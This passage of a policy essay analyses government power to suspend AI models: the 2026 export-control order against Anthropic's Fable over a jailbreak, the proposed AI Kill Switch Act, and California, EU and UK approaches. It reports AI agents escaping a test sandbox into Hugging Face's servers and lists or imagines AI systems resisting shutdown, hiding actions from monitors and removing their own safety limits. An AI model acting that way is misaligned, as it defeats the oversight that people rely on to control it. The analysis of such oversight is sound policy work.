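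In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority was at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. That argument would better justify blocking such answers than blocking every foreign user. Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricts the two models and does not mention their answers. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, which makes a ruling on them less likely.

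An "is informed" letter also avoids checks that slow down ordinary licensing. Decisions on licence applications normally involve the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The letter had no end date, so the power was already as fast as a pre-delegated one but had no deadline for confirmation.

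### The dispute about the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials had asked the NSA to review Amazon's findings and believed they had proof. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws.

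Anthropic later tested the same requests on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tried could do the same. These are a company's tests of its own product, but outsiders broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar case in an open letter. The government has not published evidence of anything worse, so on the public record the danger looks small.

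Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said it followed the government's own evaluation, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers examined Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two statements don't quite conflict, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but it would help to see what CAISI told Lutnick before he signed the order.

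The two sides also disagree about what the government knew before the release. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable. A source close to the company had earlier said only that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object. An administration official said that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

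Some officials may have wanted controls for reasons other than the jailbreak. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pressing for them before the release, because Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations that were not on a government-approved list of 111. The Defense Department was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. This doesn't show that the jailbreak was a pretext, but because Lutnick gave no reasons, nobody outside the government can rule that out. A written explanation would have protected both him and Anthropic.

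### Getting the models back

The first talks in Washington ended without agreement. On 26 June the government let about a hundred American organisations use Mythos 5 again, in another letter from Lutnick described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. Lutnick said Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

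Fable was unavailable for about 18 days. In the earlier invented example of a model that attacks other systems, a needless suspension cost users $2 million an hour. At that rate, 18 days would cost them about $860 million. The suspension lasted so long partly because the trigger was missing. Anthropic did not know what standard Fable had failed, so it had to negotiate over what would satisfy the government.

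### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the secretary of homeland security an explicit power to suspend AI models. The bill goes first to a committee. It will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it becomes law by then.

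The bill covers a company that offers an AI system to others, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary would have to update these definitions every year. The current definitions would probably exclude the medium-sized firm that loses control of an adapted model in Colgan and colleagues' scenario. They might also exclude an unreleased model, since it has no customers and earns nothing.

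A covered company must be able to stop its model from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut it down. When the department writes the detailed rules, it must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. That last option could keep a hospital's software working during a suspension.

The secretary may give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

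- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

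Only the second kind requires harm, so an official could act before anyone had died. But the last kind is so broad that it could arguably cover a shopping assistant that keeps recommending the wrong shoes. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The secretary makes the determination "acting through the Director" of CISA, and must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, though neither has to agree. The company must carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has done so. CISA checks compliance, for example by inspecting the site. A company that disobeys an emergency order risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance to be heard.

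A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Under general law, the court could suspend the order while it considers the case, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

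The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not specify when the model may run again. The secretary must report to Congress on each order but has no deadline for doing so. There is also no deadline for consulting the other two officials, and no exception if one of them can't be reached. The person who gives an order also reviews it. The bill does not name anyone to act when the secretary is out of contact.

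General law partly fills this last gap. The Homeland Security Act lets the secretary delegate functions to any officer or employee of the department, unless the act provides otherwise. The bill would become part of that act, so the secretary could probably delegate this power to the CISA director in writing in advance. A company's lawyers might object that the bill has the secretary make the determination through the director but names only the secretary to give the order. That objection would probably fail, because American courts usually presume that department heads may delegate. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that expressly allows delegation, as it has already done for emergency directives.

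The department also has a line of succession, which starts with the deputy secretary. The under secretary for management takes over if "absence, disability, or vacancy" leaves neither the secretary nor the deputy available. The word "absence" makes this rule clearer than the presidential ones, though an official would still have to decide whether five hours on an aircraft counts as absence.

Whoever acts would depend heavily on CISA, which was in poor condition in June 2026. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and that the agency had lacked a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office in January 2025.

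### Whether it covers the incidents that inspired it

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the Fable order. The bill's requirement to maintain an off switch would be relevant to both, but its emergency power might not apply to either.

Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as happening in a controlled environment. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the controlled environment ended at the sandbox, so the agents' actions on Hugging Face's servers were outside the test. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't define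 "other structured testing" or limit it to a controlled environment. It would be strange if a company could avoid a shutdown order because its model had escaped from a test, since that may be when an order is most needed. The drafters could prevent this by stating that the exclusion ends once a system affects anything outside the test environment.

The Fable case fits even less well. Amazon's researchers were testing the model's safeguards, which is close to the bill's definition of red-teaming. Fable did what its users asked, and did not hide anything from a monitor or resist being shut down. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions a "credible risk" only when describing the measures companies may have to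 be able to take, from slowing a system to shutting it down. The government can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. A future commerce secretary worried about a jailbreak would probably still use export law.

### A Sunday at 2 a.m.

Suppose a large American company sells an AI system that helps run water utilities. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a utility phones CISA because the system has removed its own safety limits and is changing chemical settings at several plants. The company's night manager blames a faulty update and wants to wait for the engineers. The secretary of homeland security is on a flight and unreachable until 7 a.m.

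The system has altered its safety restrictions without permission, so this is a covered incident. By 2:20 the CISA director is awake and convinced. The commerce secretary answers the phone at 2:30, but the director of national intelligence does not answer until 3:30. How soon the order goes out depends on the arrangements:

| Arrangement | Time of the order |
|---|---|
| Only the secretary may decide | 7:15 |
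| The deputy secretary may act during the flight | 3:45 |
| The deputy may act, and consultation ends after 15 minutes | 2:45 |
| The CISA director may act, and consultation ends after 15 minutes | 2:35 |

If the system does $10 million of damage an hour, the last arrangement prevents about $47 million more than the first. Nearly all of that comes from using the deputy and limiting the consultation. Letting the director decide saves only another ten minutes, or less than $2 million. If the bill's sponsors make only one change to speed up orders, it should therefore be a deadline for consultation. These figures assume that the deputy answers the phone, which is far from certain at 2 a.m. on a Sunday unless there is an on-call rota.

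The example also favors the company by assuming it can see the chemical settings changing. A company that can see this can stop its own system faster than any of these officials could act. The order is useful here only because the night manager has misread the problem, much as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026.

Suppose the night manager was right and the order was a mistake. If the order went out at 2:35, the company can ask for reconsideration at once, but the secretary doesn't have to respond until 2:35 on Friday, and the order stays in effect even then. At $2 million an hour, a five-day suspension would cost $240 million. A company that took its full 48 hours to prepare a petition could wait until the following Sunday for a response.

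### California, Europe and Britain

California would be the most important state to adopt such a power because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom issued the order in September and asked a group of experts how the state could ensure that someone could shut down a dangerous model. The recommendations, published on 18 November, appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would require companies to prepare shutdown procedures and have them verified, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

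Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself. This limit is sensible because a willing company can usually act before an official can give an order. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 48 hours, compared with 15 days both now and under the federal bill. These are still recommendations, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

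The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask a provider to reduce a serious risk from an AI model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are better suited to a dispute lasting months than to an emergency. The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure. In urgent cases it can act without waiting for a response, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. The Commission also normally decides as a body of 27 members. Its rules let it empower a single member to take management or administrative measures,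 but recalling a model used by millions of people may be too important to count as one. The AI Act also generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, which raises the same doubt about the Hugging Face incident as the American bill does.

| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | California's plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Commerce Department | Homeland security secretary, through CISA's director | "The state" | European Commission |
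| Trigger | National security concern, not explained | A covered incident has occurred | An emergency in which the company won't act | Breach of the act, or a serious risk across the EU |
| Measures | Licence for any foreign user | Anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown | Immediate shutdown | Reducing the risk, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Later confirmation | None | None | Not in the governor's summary | None |
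| Challenge | Ordinary lawsuit | Petition within 48 hours, court within 60 days | Not in the governor's summary | EU courts |
| Status | Withdrawn on 30 June | Introduced on 23 July | Recommendation | In force |

Britain has chosen not to have such a power for now. The government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The quotation in the title refers to systems built in the United States, which a British minister could probably block within Britain but could not stop from running elsewhere. British users had already learned in June that the US government could switch off a model they relied on.

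The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would strengthen orders like Lutnick's by extending export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. It would settle some of the legal doubts about the June order but would not add a trigger, an expiry date or an appeal. Like Lieu and Moran's bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law.

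### What supporters and critics want

Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to stop one that goes wrong. The bill's sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. The poll is evidence of support for that requirement, but much weaker evidence that voters want a particular official to be able to order a shutdown outside working hours.

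Even Anthropic, in the same statement that complained about the June order, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The disagreement is therefore mostly about conditions. In October, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objected that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. On paper, the bill specifies who would use it, but its broad definition of lost control largely leaves the secretary to decide when a shutdown is justified.

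In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Maldonado argues that companies should get written notice, time to fix the problem and a right of appeal. Officials would have to try narrower measures first unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe. They would also have to show that the dangerous capability was not already available from foreign models or from open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. This last requirement would have been a good test for Fable, because blocking one source of a common capability achieves little. It makes less sense for the water utilities, where the danger comes from what one system is doing to the plants, whether or not a Chinese model could do the same.

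The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues for published criteria for restricting AI models. Under its proposal, CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department could restrict one only after CAISI issued a written finding. For an emergency suspension, the government would have to find broad, ongoing harm and show its evidence to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

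Separating the evaluator from the enforcer would make it harder to suspend a model on a pretext, and a written finding would have given Anthropic something specific to dispute. But a 30-day limit would not have shortened the June suspension, which lasted 18 days. Requiring ongoing harm could also force an official to wait until an attack had started. The essay itself warns that companies may tell CAISI less if what they disclose can lead to a suspension. It proposes review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer, which would be difficult for a government that learns about most incidents from the companies.

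Published criteria would need a measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting one. Their proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first of these. A government should be wary of adopting a scale written by the companies it would apply to, but even a flawed one would have given Lutnick and Amodei specific criteria to discuss on 12 June.

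### A short suspension by a junior official

None of these proposals explicitly gives the power to someone below the head of a department or agency. The strongest reason to delegate it further is that a narrow power could replace a broad one. An official who may suspend a model for six hours has less need to stretch export law, and a company that knows the order will lapse at 8:35 a.m. has less reason to fight it. High rank does not guarantee a careful order. In June, several very senior people had a full day and still produced an order without reasons or an end date. An experienced CISA officer with written criteria might do better.

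The same case also gives a reason not to delegate this power to a duty officer. The officials and the company disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and a duty officer would not have had the time or expertise to settle the question. When a company refuses to act, there also tends to be an argument, which usually leaves time to wake a minister. That leaves cases like the water utilities, where the company is wrong about the facts and the harm grows by the minute, and such cases may be rare.

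An acting CISA director whom the president can replace would also find it hard to refuse a request to suspend a critic's product, and Trump's administration was already in dispute with Anthropic. A career official has more job security but answers less directly to voters. In either case, a short suspension limits the damage only if the same person can't keep renewing it, the way officials in Manipur did. The secretary should have to approve any extension, based on evidence that was not available for the first order.

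A short suspension can still be expensive. In the invented example of the attacking model, an official who could act without the leader gained $2.3 million per alarm on average, but wrongly suspended the model in an extra 19 per cent of alarms. Each extra mistake can therefore cost up to

$2.3m ÷ 0.19 ≈ $12m

before the power does more harm than good. At $2 million an hour, that allows six hours. But some costs come at once, however soon the model returns. Customers' work fails halfway through, and some of them switch to another supplier because they no longer trust this one. If these immediate costs come to $8 million, only two hours remain. If they come to more than $12 million, no suspension is short enough.

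Maldonado expects careful buyers to respond to the Fable order by splitting their work between suppliers. That would make a later suspension less disruptive, but it would cost money every day, whether or not a model is suspended.

A junior official could instead have authority only over milder measures, such as blocking the accounts involved or disabling one capability. If such a measure cost a tenth as much as a full suspension and had no immediate costs, the official would have about 60 hours to correct a mistake instead of six. In the water case, the CISA officer could tell the company to stop the system from changing chemical settings but leave it running so that the plants could still read their sensors. The company would have to build that control beforehand, but the bill only asks the department to consider requiring it.
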